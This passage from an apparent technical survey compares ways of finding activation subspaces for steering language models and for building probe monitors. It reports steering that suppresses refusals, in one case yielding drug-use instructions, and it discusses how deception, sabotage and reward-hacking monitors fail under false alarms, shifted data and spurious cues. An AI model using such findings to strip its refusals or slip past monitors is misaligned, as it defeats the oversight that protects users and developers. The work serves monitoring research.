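$$\frac16\sum_\pi g_\pi g_\pi^{\top} = m\,m^{\top} + \frac16\sum_\pi l_\pi l_\pi^{\top},$$

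so the letter parts remain in $C$ and may still supply its leading eigenvectors. An analyst who wants an active subspace for the judgment should first average the gradients over the versions of each question, and then build $C$ from these averages. This is an inference from the algebra, since the balanced vector in the study was a difference in means.

Another option is to compute the likelihood score over whole answers, using several differently worded refusals and compliant answers so that no single opening word separates the two sets. The first few tokens can still dominate the score, because the rest of a refusal is easy to predict after "I'm sorry, but". Computing the score separately for the opening and the rest would show whether they do.

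### Small steps and steering strength

Even with a good score, a gradient predicts the effect of a small step, while steering usually takes a large one. Suppose the score is

$$f = 1.5\tanh(2a) + b$$

and the activation starts at $a = b = 0$. The slope is 3 along $a$ and 1 along $b$. A step of 0.1 raises the score by 0.30 along $a$ and by 0.10 along $b$. A step of 4 raises it by only 1.5 along $a$, because the first term levels off, but by 4 along $b$. The most sensitive direction is therefore the better choice for a weak intervention and the worse one for a strong intervention.

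Gao and colleagues checked how well gradients predicted the changes in letter margins on validation prompts. The predictions explained 91% of the variation at a steering strength of 0.2 but only 68% at 0.8, the strength used on NormBank. The predictions were still about the right size overall, so the errors were mostly in how much individual prompts responded.

Steering with layer-to-layer Jacobians relies on the same linear approximation but needs no behavior score. Let $J$ be the matrix of derivatives of the activation at a later layer with respect to the activation at an earlier one. A small step $v$ at the earlier layer changes the later activation by about $Jv$, and the leading right singular vectors of $J$ make this change as large as possible. They are the leading eigenvectors of $J^{\top}J$. Averaged over prompts, this is the gradient outer-product matrix for several scores, with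 every coordinate of the later activation as a score. There is no need to compute $J$ in full. One starts with a random vector and repeats

$$v \leftarrow \frac{J^{\top}(Jv)}{\lVert J^{\top}(Jv)\rVert},$$

which converges in a few rounds if the first singular value is well above the second.

In informal tests on Qwen3 models, vectors found this way overcame a refusal and shifted multiple-choice answers about accepting correction. They worked about as well as vectors from a nonlinear search that needs more compute, so the linear approximation lost little in these tests. However, the most useful vector was sometimes not the one with the largest singular value, and adding large multiples of the vectors left the model without a clear answer more often than contrastive activation addition did. The singular values therefore give a shortlist of vectors, but someone still has to test how each one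 changes the model's replies.

### Subspaces built from the spread of activations

A steering vector can also pick up features that its training examples happen to share, such as a topic. Xenos, Plitsis and colleagues (2026), in *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering*, remove such features without using gradients. They measure all activations from the mean of the concept means. For each concept $c$, they compute the matrix $S_c$, the average of $hh^{\top}$ over that concept's examples. For a target concept $t$ and the set $\mathcal{N}$ of other concepts, they then form

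$$A_t = S_t - \frac{r}{|\mathcal{N}|}\sum_{c \in \mathcal{N}} S_c .$$

The leading eigenvectors of $A_t$ are directions along which the target's activations lie far from the center and those of other concepts do not. The steering vector is the projection of the target's mean onto these directions.

For example, suppose the target's mean is $(2, 2)$, where the first coordinate reflects the concept and the second a topic that most of its examples share. The target varies around its mean with variance 1 in each coordinate, and the other concepts have an average $S_c$ with diagonal entries 1 and 9 and zeros elsewhere. With $r = 1$,

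$$A_t = \begin{pmatrix} 5 & 4 \\ 4 & 5 \end{pmatrix} - \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ 0 & 9 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 4 & 4 \\ 4 & -4 \end{pmatrix}.$$

Projecting the mean onto the leading eigenvector gives about $(2.4, 1.0)$, so the topic component is now less than half as large as the concept component.

Xenos and colleagues tested this by drawing about 90% of the training examples for ten concepts from a single topic. The steering score fell by 46% without the projection but by only 12% with it. The unprojected vector had a cosine of 0.85 with the topic direction, compared with 0.07 for the projected one. The method also beat six other steering methods in all 12 combinations of three models and four benchmarks. A written instruction was still better on AxBench, where it scored 0.97 in Llama-3.1-8B, compared with 0.78 for the projected vector.

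The comparison shows that a confound like the answer letter can be removed using activations alone, though the other concepts' examples would have to vary in their letters for this to work on letters. None of the six other methods used model gradients, so the comparison did not test whether covariance subspaces steer better than gradient subspaces.

Sensitivity screening in state-space models, a recurrent alternative to transformers, provides weaker evidence. In *Interpreting and Steering State-Space Models via Activation Subspace Bottlenecks*, Mohan, Gupta and colleagues (2026) selected parts of the Mamba model's activations that varied strongly across inputs, then measured the effect of setting each to zero. They kept 668 of 768 parts and multiplied each by 5 or 2, depending on how much its removal had reduced accuracy. Similar interventions improved results on six benchmarks by an average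 of 8.27% across seven models. But a screen that keeps 87% of the candidates hardly tests whether the most sensitive ones are best, and the benchmarks measured capabilities such as question answering, not safety.

### Different vectors with the same effect

If a vector steers a behavior well, it is tempting to conclude that the vector is the model's representation of that behavior. Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026), in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*, argue that the conclusion does not follow. Let $J$ now be the matrix of derivatives of the output logits with respect to the activation. If $Jv_0 = 0$, then

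$$J(v + v_0) = Jv,$$

so $v$ and $v + v_0$ have the same effect on the output to first order, although they may point in very different directions.

The argument requires a direction $v_0$ that does not affect the output. The full set of logits may have no such direction, especially one that works for every prompt, because the matrix changes with the context. The argument is much stronger for a single score. Adding an eigenvector of $C$ with a zero eigenvalue to a steering vector leaves the score unchanged to first order, so only the vector's projection onto the remaining eigenvectors matters. The NormBank vectors are an example, since removing 84.6% of their squared length hardly changed the letter effect.

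The experiments by Venkatesh and Kurapath are less convincing than the algebra. They steered two models toward five traits, such as formality and politeness, and used classifiers to score the text. For each trait, they compared a vector from a difference of averages with one from PCA. The two vectors had cosines between −0.54 and 0.32, yet led to similar classifier scores. However, this comparison measures only the difference between the two vectors' effects, which would also be small if neither vector changed the trait.

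Venkatesh and Kurapath also added random perpendicular vectors, which barely changed the classifier scores but moved the logits much more. In Qwen2.5-3B, adding a perpendicular vector of equal length shifted the logits by 85% to 105% as much as the original steering had, so the output was clearly sensitive to those directions. They point out that this shift was smaller than the one from replacing the steering vector with a random vector, at 0.67 to 0.73 times its size in that model. But the replacement changes the activation by about $\sqrt2$ times as much, so we would expect a ratio near 0.71 from the lengths alone.

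They estimated that 86% to 94% of the dimensions have no effect on the output, based on how little the activations vary along them. But the output can have its steepest slope along a direction in which the activations never vary, as the score $3a + b$ illustrates.

### Side effects on other behaviors

Two vectors with the same effect on one score can differ in their effects on everything else. In *SteeringSafety*, Siu, Crispino and colleagues (2026) measured such side effects for five steering methods in three models, using 18 datasets that cover nine aspects of safety and capability. Let $y_d$ be the score on dataset $d$ before steering and $y_d'$ the score after. Their two measures are

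$$\text{effectiveness} = \operatorname{mean}_{\text{target}}\frac{y_d' - y_d}{1 - y_d}, \qquad \text{entanglement} = \sqrt{\operatorname{mean}_{\text{other}}\,(y_d' - y_d)^2}.$$

The first measure is the share of the possible improvement in the target behavior that steering achieves, and the second is the typical change in all other behaviors.

Methods that remove a difference-in-means direction were the most effective at suppressing refusal but also tended to make models more sycophantic. Across all interventions, social behaviors worsened by as much as 76%, while average entanglement with reasoning stayed below 2%. Steering against hallucination shifted the models' political answers by up to 28% to the left in one case and 25% to the right in another.

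The researchers normally discarded any vector that changed the model's predictions on ordinary instructions too much. Without this filter, steering was more effective against refusal and hallucination, but entanglement often more than doubled. Applying the vector only to prompts that resembled the target cases reduced entanglement, except when the target was bias.

None of the five methods used model gradients, so the benchmark does not show how sensitive directions would compare. Gradients could at least help predict side effects. Let $C_{\text{side}}$ be the gradient outer-product matrix for scores that should stay constant. The vector that raises the target score most, for a given amount of side effects and length, is proportional to

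$$\big(C_{\text{side}} + \mu I\big)^{-1}\,\bar g ,$$

where $\mu$ sets the penalty on length. If $\bar g = (1, 1)$, $\mu = 1$, and the side scores have a mean squared slope of 9 along the first coordinate and 0 along the second, this gives $(0.1, 1)$. The prediction again holds only for small steps.

Some directions may be harmful to disturb because many tasks use them. In *DecodeShare*, Shao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) collected activations while models generated answers to a variety of tasks, and looked for principal components along which the activations varied in every task. These components made up only a few percent of the dimensions, but removing them during generation reduced accuracy far more than removing other directions matched for number and size. Common steering vectors overlapped with this shared subspace, and projecting out the overlap helped only on some tasks. Shao and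 colleagues also found that tests during generation were better than tests on prompt activations at predicting which steering vectors would work.

### A fair comparison of the four methods

An experiment on refusal could combine these controls with a common recipe for turning each method's result into a steering vector.

1. Fix the model, layer, token position and training prompts. Use pairs of harmful and harmless requests with matched topics, and score them by the likelihood of several differently worded refusals and compliant answers.
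2. Have each method supply an eight-dimensional subspace. The active subspace comes from the leading eigenvectors of $C$. Gradient attribution and total Sobol indices each choose eight directions from the same list of candidates, and causal patching learns eight from full-sized swaps.
3. Project the same difference-in-means vector onto each subspace and steer with the result. As baselines, include the unprojected vector, the average gradient, a covariance subspace, random subspaces and a written instruction.
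4. Compare the vectors at several strengths, chosen so that each shifts the model's predictions on neutral text by the same amount.
5. Generate full replies to kinds of requests that were absent from training. Have judges rate them for refusal and coherence, and measure side effects on other behaviors.
6. Repeat everything with new samples of prompts, and report the total number of model runs for each method.

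The pattern of results would also help explain any differences. If the gradient-based vectors raise the likelihood score most but do not change the judged replies, the score is a poor measure of refusal. If they work better than the other vectors at low strengths but worse at high ones, the likely cause is that the score levels off along those directions. If every projected vector does worse than the unprojected one at the same level of disturbance, the subspaces are missing something that refusal depends on.

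## Whether the same directions are good for monitoring

A monitor needs a direction along which activations from ordinary, unaltered runs differ between the cases it should flag and those it should ignore. Unlike a steering direction, this direction doesn't have to change what the model does. A model gradient can be a poor choice for monitoring because it can point mostly along a coordinate that hardly varies in ordinary use, as the score $3a + b$ illustrated.

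### Reading a behavior and changing it

Suppose an activation has two coordinates, $u$ and $v$, and the refusal margin is $5u$. $u$ averages 0 with a standard deviation of 0.1 on both harmful and harmless requests. $v$ averages 1 on harmful requests and −1 on harmless ones, with a standard deviation of 0.5.

The gradient outer-product matrix $C$ has a single nonzero eigenvalue, 25, with eigenvector along $u$. A monitor that reads $u$ does no better than chance, while one that reads $v$ is almost always right, even though adding any amount to $v$ leaves the margin unchanged. A monitor is most useful in cases like this, where the model responds to both kinds of request in the same way but its activations distinguish them.

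The usual summary of a monitor's accuracy is the AUROC, the probability that a random case with the behavior gets a higher reading than a random case without it. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. In the example, the AUROC is 0.5 for $u$ and 0.998 for $v$.

A monitor can even work on activations that did not influence the behavior. *AgentDecept* (2026), a benchmark of deception by tool-using agents, replayed the transcripts of Gemini agents through a different model, GLM-4.7-Flash, and trained linear probes on GLM's activations. The probe for falsification reached an AUROC of 0.979 on these transcripts, even though GLM's activations could not have influenced what Gemini did.

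If $u$ and $v$ are uncorrelated, weighting $C$ by the covariance of the activations still picks out $u$, because all the variation in the score comes from $u$. Running the model gives the score directly, so a probe is useful only if it reveals something the output does not yet show. Sadeghi and Becker tested a probe on factual questions, reading the activation before the model answered. They compared it with the entropy of the first answer token, which measures how widely the model spreads its probabilities. The probe was better at predicting whether any of six attempts would be correct. But in all three models, it was no better than entropy at distinguishing hesitant errors from errors the model kept repeating.

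The best directions for monitoring and steering can differ even when the model uses the signal that the monitor reads. Suppose the activation is $(s + 3n,\; n)$ and the refusal margin is its first coordinate. The signal $s$ averages 1 on harmful requests and −1 on harmless ones, with a standard deviation of 0.5 in each group. The other term, $n$, is unrelated variation, such as prompt length, scaled to have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The difference in means is $(2, 0)$, which points along the margin's gradient and is therefore the best steering direction. As a monitor, it has an AUROC of only 0.68 because $n$ adds so much noise. Subtracting three times the second coordinate from the first recovers $s$ and raises the AUROC to 0.998. However, adding a unit vector along this probe direction, $(1, -3)$, raises the margin by only 0.32, compared with 1 along the first coordinate.

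Sadeghi and Becker measured the same trade-off in their three models. They formed a family of directions,

$$w_\lambda \propto (\Sigma_W + \lambda I)^{-1} r,$$

where $r$ is the difference in means and $\Sigma_W$ is the covariance of the activations within each class. A small $\lambda$ corrects strongly for unrelated variation, as the probe in the example does, and a very large one gives back the difference in means. For truthfulness and for sentiment, the best probes had AUROCs of 0.96 to 0.98, compared with 0.60 to 0.89 for the difference in means. The best steering directions always lay closer to the difference in means than the best probes did.

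For truthfulness, steering with the best probe shifted the model's answers only 21% to 64% as much as steering with the difference in means, at an equal side effect on neutral text. For sentiment, the two were about equally strong.

*Perfect Detection, Failed Control* (2026) measures the gap by the cosine between a direction that detects fake entities and one that controls refusal. But a low cosine is ambiguous. In the example, the cosine between the probe and the gradient is only 0.32, yet the probe measures exactly the part of the refusal margin that differs between harmful and harmless requests.

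### Recursive Feature Machines and linear probes

Beaglehole and colleagues make the most extensive case for using the same directions for monitoring and steering, in a study posted in 2025 and published in *Science* in February 2026. They start with prompts labelled for a concept and fit a Recursive Feature Machine (RFM), the kernel classifier described in "The case for active subspaces", to the activations at every layer. To monitor the concept, they train a second predictor that combines information from the layers. To steer, they add the leading eigenvector of each layer's final RFM matrix to that layer's activations. According to UC San Diego's *A New Method to Steer AI Output Uncovers Vulnerabilities and Potential Improvements*, the published study covers 512 concepts, and finding and steering one took under a minute on a single GPU and fewer than 500 training examples.

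The steering worked on a wide range of concepts. In the preprint, Beaglehole and colleagues made models translate Python programs into JavaScript by adding vectors, without telling them to translate. A judge model gave RFM vectors the highest ratings, and PCA vectors produced no valid program. Of 15 top-rated programs, 14 ran and passed at least five tests, and the other did so after a stray brace was removed. The researchers also steered product reviews smoothly from negative to positive and made Llama-3.1-8B take "Newton" to mean either the physicist or an American football player. Reducing the refusal concept made a model give instructions for using cocaine.

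RFM had no advantage in translation between human languages, where all the methods scored almost the same. For English to Mandarin in Llama-3.1-8B, RFM averaged 3.92 out of 4, linear regression 3.95 and difference-in-means 3.94. Several of the more striking results are individual examples, so they show that the vectors can work but not how often they do.

For monitoring, the important comparison is with ordinary linear probes, which are simpler to fit and tune. The preprint reports F1 scores, where 1 means no errors, on three detection benchmarks: harmful requests to agents (AgentHarm), toxic messages (ToxicChat) and untruthful answers (TruthGen). The table shows scores averaged over Llama-3.1-8B, Llama-3.3-70B and Gemma-2-9B. "All layers" combines the outputs of the same type of predictor applied to each layer.

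| Monitor | AgentHarm | ToxicChat | TruthGen |
|---|---|---|---|
| RFM, all layers | 0.747 | 0.726 | 0.881 |
| Linear regression, all layers | 0.783 | 0.717 | 0.892 |
| Logistic regression, all layers | 0.742 | 0.705 | 0.880 |
| RFM, best layer | 0.800 | 0.626 | 0.890 |
| Linear regression, best layer | 0.712 | 0.685 | 0.888 |
| Logistic regression, best layer | 0.677 | 0.656 | 0.874 |

When all layers were combined, linear regression beat RFM on two of the three benchmarks. A mixture of RFM and linear regression did best on AgentHarm, at 0.817, but did worse than either method alone on ToxicChat. Combining layers helped more consistently than RFM did. For logistic regression, it raised the score in eight of the nine combinations of model and benchmark and left the ninth unchanged.

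The preprint's results on detecting hallucinations are similar. On HaluEval with Llama-3.1-8B, combined RFM was 93.8% accurate and combined logistic probes were 93.5% accurate, while logistic regression was more accurate at the single best layer. RFM had a larger lead on another benchmark, FAVA, at 68.4% to 61.4%. But the uncertainties reported for Gemma on FAVA were 3 to 5 points for most of the combined methods, so a 7-point gap on this benchmark is only weak evidence.

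Beaglehole and colleagues also found that their monitors were mostly more accurate than GPT-4o, a 2024 model that they asked for a verdict. That comparison is now out of date, and on AgentHarm it was weak even at the time. GPT-4o had an accuracy of 53% and an F1 score of 0.127 there. Together, these imply that it correctly flagged only about 3% of all requests, although about half were harmful. It apparently answered "no" to nearly everything, so a different question or a lower threshold might have changed the result completely.

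RFM is therefore a good way to build a monitor, but its predictor gradients give it no clear advantage over a linear probe. Beaglehole and colleagues say that perhaps their most surprising finding is that directions which distinguish concepts can also steer them. They use a diagram to show that this isn't guaranteed, since two groups of activations can be easy to separate, but not along the direction that turns one into the other.

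### False alarms

A probe with a high AUROC can still be unusable as a monitor, because most traffic is harmless and even a small false-alarm rate produces many alarms. *AgentDecept*'s falsification probe caught 56.8% of the transcripts with falsification when its threshold was set to flag 2% of neutral turns, but only 18.9% when it was set to flag 1%. With an AUROC of 0.979, the probe would catch about 71% at the 1% setting if the scores for neutral turns and for falsification followed bell curves of equal width. The much lower figure suggests that a few neutral turns get very high scores, which hardly affect the AUROC but force the threshold up.

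Agents also take many turns, and each turn can set off an alarm. Suppose 10 of 1,000 agent runs contain falsification, each run has 20 turns, and false alarms on different turns are independent. At the 2% setting, the monitor catches about 6 of the 10 and wrongly flags about 330 harmless runs. At 1%, it catches about 2 and wrongly flags about 180. False alarms probably cluster in certain runs, which would reduce the number of harmless runs flagged, but someone would still have to review far more harmless runs than harmful ones.

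AUROC can also understate a probe's value. *Telling FIBS* (2026) trained probes to recognize falsehoods and tested them on SHADE-Arena, where agents try to carry out sabotage unnoticed. The probes had fairly similar AUROCs to a monitor based on the language model Kimi K3. But at a 1% false-positive rate, the best probe for each agent flagged a larger share of steps than the monitor did after the sabotage began. The gap was largest on a 397-billion-parameter Qwen model, at 25 to 28 percentage points. Choosing the best probe for each agent gives the probes some advantage, but probably not that much.

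Probes also take very little computation, since the model has already produced the activations. *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* found that probes on Llama-3.3-70B performed about as well as language-model monitors with 8 to 12 billion parameters on new kinds of data. The paper suggests using a probe as a first filter that passes suspicious cases to a monitor that needs more computation. The filter can have a higher false-alarm rate because its alarms use computing time instead of human attention.

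### When the data shift

A threshold is only valid for the data used to set it. In the example with the activation $(s + 3n,\; n)$, the probe cancels $n$ exactly. Suppose we set its threshold so that 1% of harmless requests exceed it, which catches 95% of harmful ones. Then users start writing in another language, the activation becomes $(s + 2n,\; n)$, and the probe's output becomes $s - n$. Its AUROC falls only from 0.998 to 0.90, which understates the damage, because at the same threshold the false-alarm rate rises from 1% to 15% and the share of harmful requests missed rises from 5% to 23%.

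This kind of failure is a practical problem for deployed systems. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) found that probes complement text classifiers well at detecting requests for help with cyberattacks, but concluded that robustness to shifted data remains difficult for both probes and language-model classifiers. Performance also depends on the type of probe. On politically motivated falsehoods, AUROCs in *Telling FIBS* ranged from 0.89 for a linear ensemble to 0.98 for the best type.

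A probe can also fail because it has learned something other than the behavior. In *The Probe Detected the Banner, Not the Attack*, a probe on a web-browsing agent separated clean pages from pages with malicious instructions with an AUROC of 0.998. The instructions appeared in a visible overlay, and the labels recorded only whether a page had the overlay. A baseline that used only four metadata values did about as well. The result is therefore not evidence that the model had recognized an attack, and an overlay with harmless text might also have triggered the probe.

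*Internal-State Probes Read the Situation, Not the Action*, by Fomin, David and LeVi, examined whether probes can identify a harmful action before an agent takes it. It tested three methods in three model families and reports negative results for all three methods. One test used emotion vectors in a scenario where the agent could resort to blackmail. Tense situations and harmful choices often occur together in the training data, but a model can face such a situation and still behave well. *From Reward-Hack Activations to Agentic Risk States* likewise found that a high reading for reward hacking (exploiting flaws in how a task is scored) did not necessarily lead to an exploit at the next step. Adding the entropy of the model's predictions and the context of the decision improved the forecasts.

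Haralambiev (2026) argues that deception probes are also limited because they assume an internal conflict between a model's aims and how it presents itself. A harmful model without that conflict, such as one that regards its behavior as right, might not produce the pattern the probe has learned. Its harmful output must still come from some computation, so a method that starts from the output does not depend on the conflict. This is a reason to try sensitivity analysis, but no experiment has yet shown that it finds such models.

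### Checking what a probe reads

Sensitivity analysis could help a monitor by testing whether a probe's direction also affects the behavior. *The Confidence Manifold* (2026) reports a simple version of this test for a probe that predicts whether a model's answers are correct. It derived the direction from 200 questions and added it to the activations on 617 others, at strengths from −5 to 5. The learned direction had a statistically significant effect, while a random direction changed the result by 0.8 percentage points and a perpendicular one by 0.3, both well within chance.

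Adding a direction shows that it can affect the behavior, but not that the model normally relies on it. The blog post *A necessity check for linear safety probes* therefore proposes also removing the direction and checking whether the behavior becomes rarer. Removing the difference-in-means direction for refusal made refusals rarer in Llama-3 but increased them by 3 percentage points in Gemma-2. The post attributes the increase to unrelated variation that happened to correlate with the labels. When the direction was recomputed after projecting out the largest component of the variation within each class, removing it cut refusals by 17 points. In Llama-3, removing a logistic probe's direction had no effect on sycophancy, although the probe detected it well.

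The post turns this into a rule in which the analyst tests the original direction if its cosine with the corrected direction is at least 0.8, and tests the corrected one otherwise. A working direction existed in 17 of the 22 cases, and the rule picked one in all 17, but the author chose the cutoff using the same cases. The post also reports that every probe reached an AUROC of at least 0.91, but its table lists one at 0.49.

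A probe that fails the removal test may still be an excellent monitor, as the GLM probe for Gemini's transcripts shows. The test matters because it bears on how well a probe will work on shifted data. A signal that merely accompanies a behavior, like the banner, can stop predicting it when circumstances change. This should be less likely for a signal the model uses to produce the behavior.

*Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors* (2025) provides the best evidence for this argument. Huang, Tao and colleagues predicted whether a model's answers would be correct on five tasks, and tested the predictions after changing details such as the currency in a question about prices. For tasks with a known mechanism, they used distributed alignment search (DAS), the swap-based method from "The case for causal patching", to find the subspace that carries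 an intermediate variable. They then copied the contents of that subspace from each new prompt into several prompts that the model answers correctly. If the model then gave the same answer as it had given on the new prompt, they predicted that this answer was correct.

On familiar data, this method was about as good as the model's own confidence or slightly better. On shifted data, its average AUROC was 13.84% higher than that of earlier methods, including probes chosen without regard to causal role. However, the study concerns correctness, not deception, and it found the subspaces by swapping activations rather than averaging gradients. The copying also requires several extra runs per prompt, but a second method in the study only reads the causal subspace and also did better than the earlier methods on shifted data.

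### Choosing a subspace by sensitivity or by labels

The closest existing test of a gradient-based subspace for monitoring comes from Shafran and Geva. For each of 50 concepts, they computed a matrix that measures how strongly the model's predictions for the next several tokens respond to small changes in the activation. At one activation, with $p_y$ the probability of token $y$, it equals

$$\sum_y p_y\, \nabla \log p_y\, (\nabla \log p_y)^{\top},$$

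so its average over prompts is a version of $C$ for the model's whole output instead of a single score. They kept up to 128 leading eigenvectors and trained a linear probe that had to stay within their span.

With 128 eigenvectors, the median accuracy was 90.4%, compared with 93.8% for a probe that could use the whole activation. This raises the error rate from 6.2% to 9.6%, or by about half, though Shafran and Geva call the decrease in accuracy small. The median steering score rose by between 17% and 118%, depending on the model, often to about the level of difference-in-means. This may be a good trade for an engineer who wants one direction for both monitoring and steering, but the unconstrained probe was better for monitoring alone.

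The experiment does not show whether sensitivity is a good way to choose a subspace for monitoring. Activations vary mostly along relatively few directions, so a probe on a random 128-dimensional subspace might also be accurate. The concepts tested, such as expressions of trust and geographic locations, have little to do with safety. The accuracy figures also do not measure performance on shifted data, where a causal subspace should do better.

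A decisive test would hold the model, layer, training labels and number of dimensions fixed, and vary only how the analyst chooses the subspace. It would compare the leading eigenvectors of $C$, those of the covariance-weighted $C$, directions from an RFM or another classifier fitted to the labels, principal components, and random directions. The score used to compute $C$ would have to track the behavior itself, since a subspace for answer letters would not help detect deception. The analyst would train the same linear classifier inside each subspace and set each threshold to give a 1% false-alarm rate on harmless conversations. With about 10,000 independent harmless conversations, the standard error of that rate would be 0.1 percentage points.

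The analyst would then keep the thresholds fixed and test the monitors on new topics, languages and kinds of agent. Each test set should pair harmful cases with harmless ones in the same situation, so that a monitor cannot succeed by detecting a banner or a tense scenario. Comparing the monitors with an unconstrained probe, a metadata baseline and a current language-model monitor would show whether any of the subspaces is worth using.

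For monitoring, a subspace chosen by sensitivity is better than one chosen by labels only if, on the shifted data, it catches more harmful cases without a higher rate of false alarms. Lower accuracy on the original data is not a reason to reject it, because ignoring correlations that hold only in the training data should reduce accuracy somewhat on that data. If the subspace chosen by labels also does better on the shifted data, an engineer should build the monitor from labels and use sensitivity analysis only to check which directions the monitor uses.
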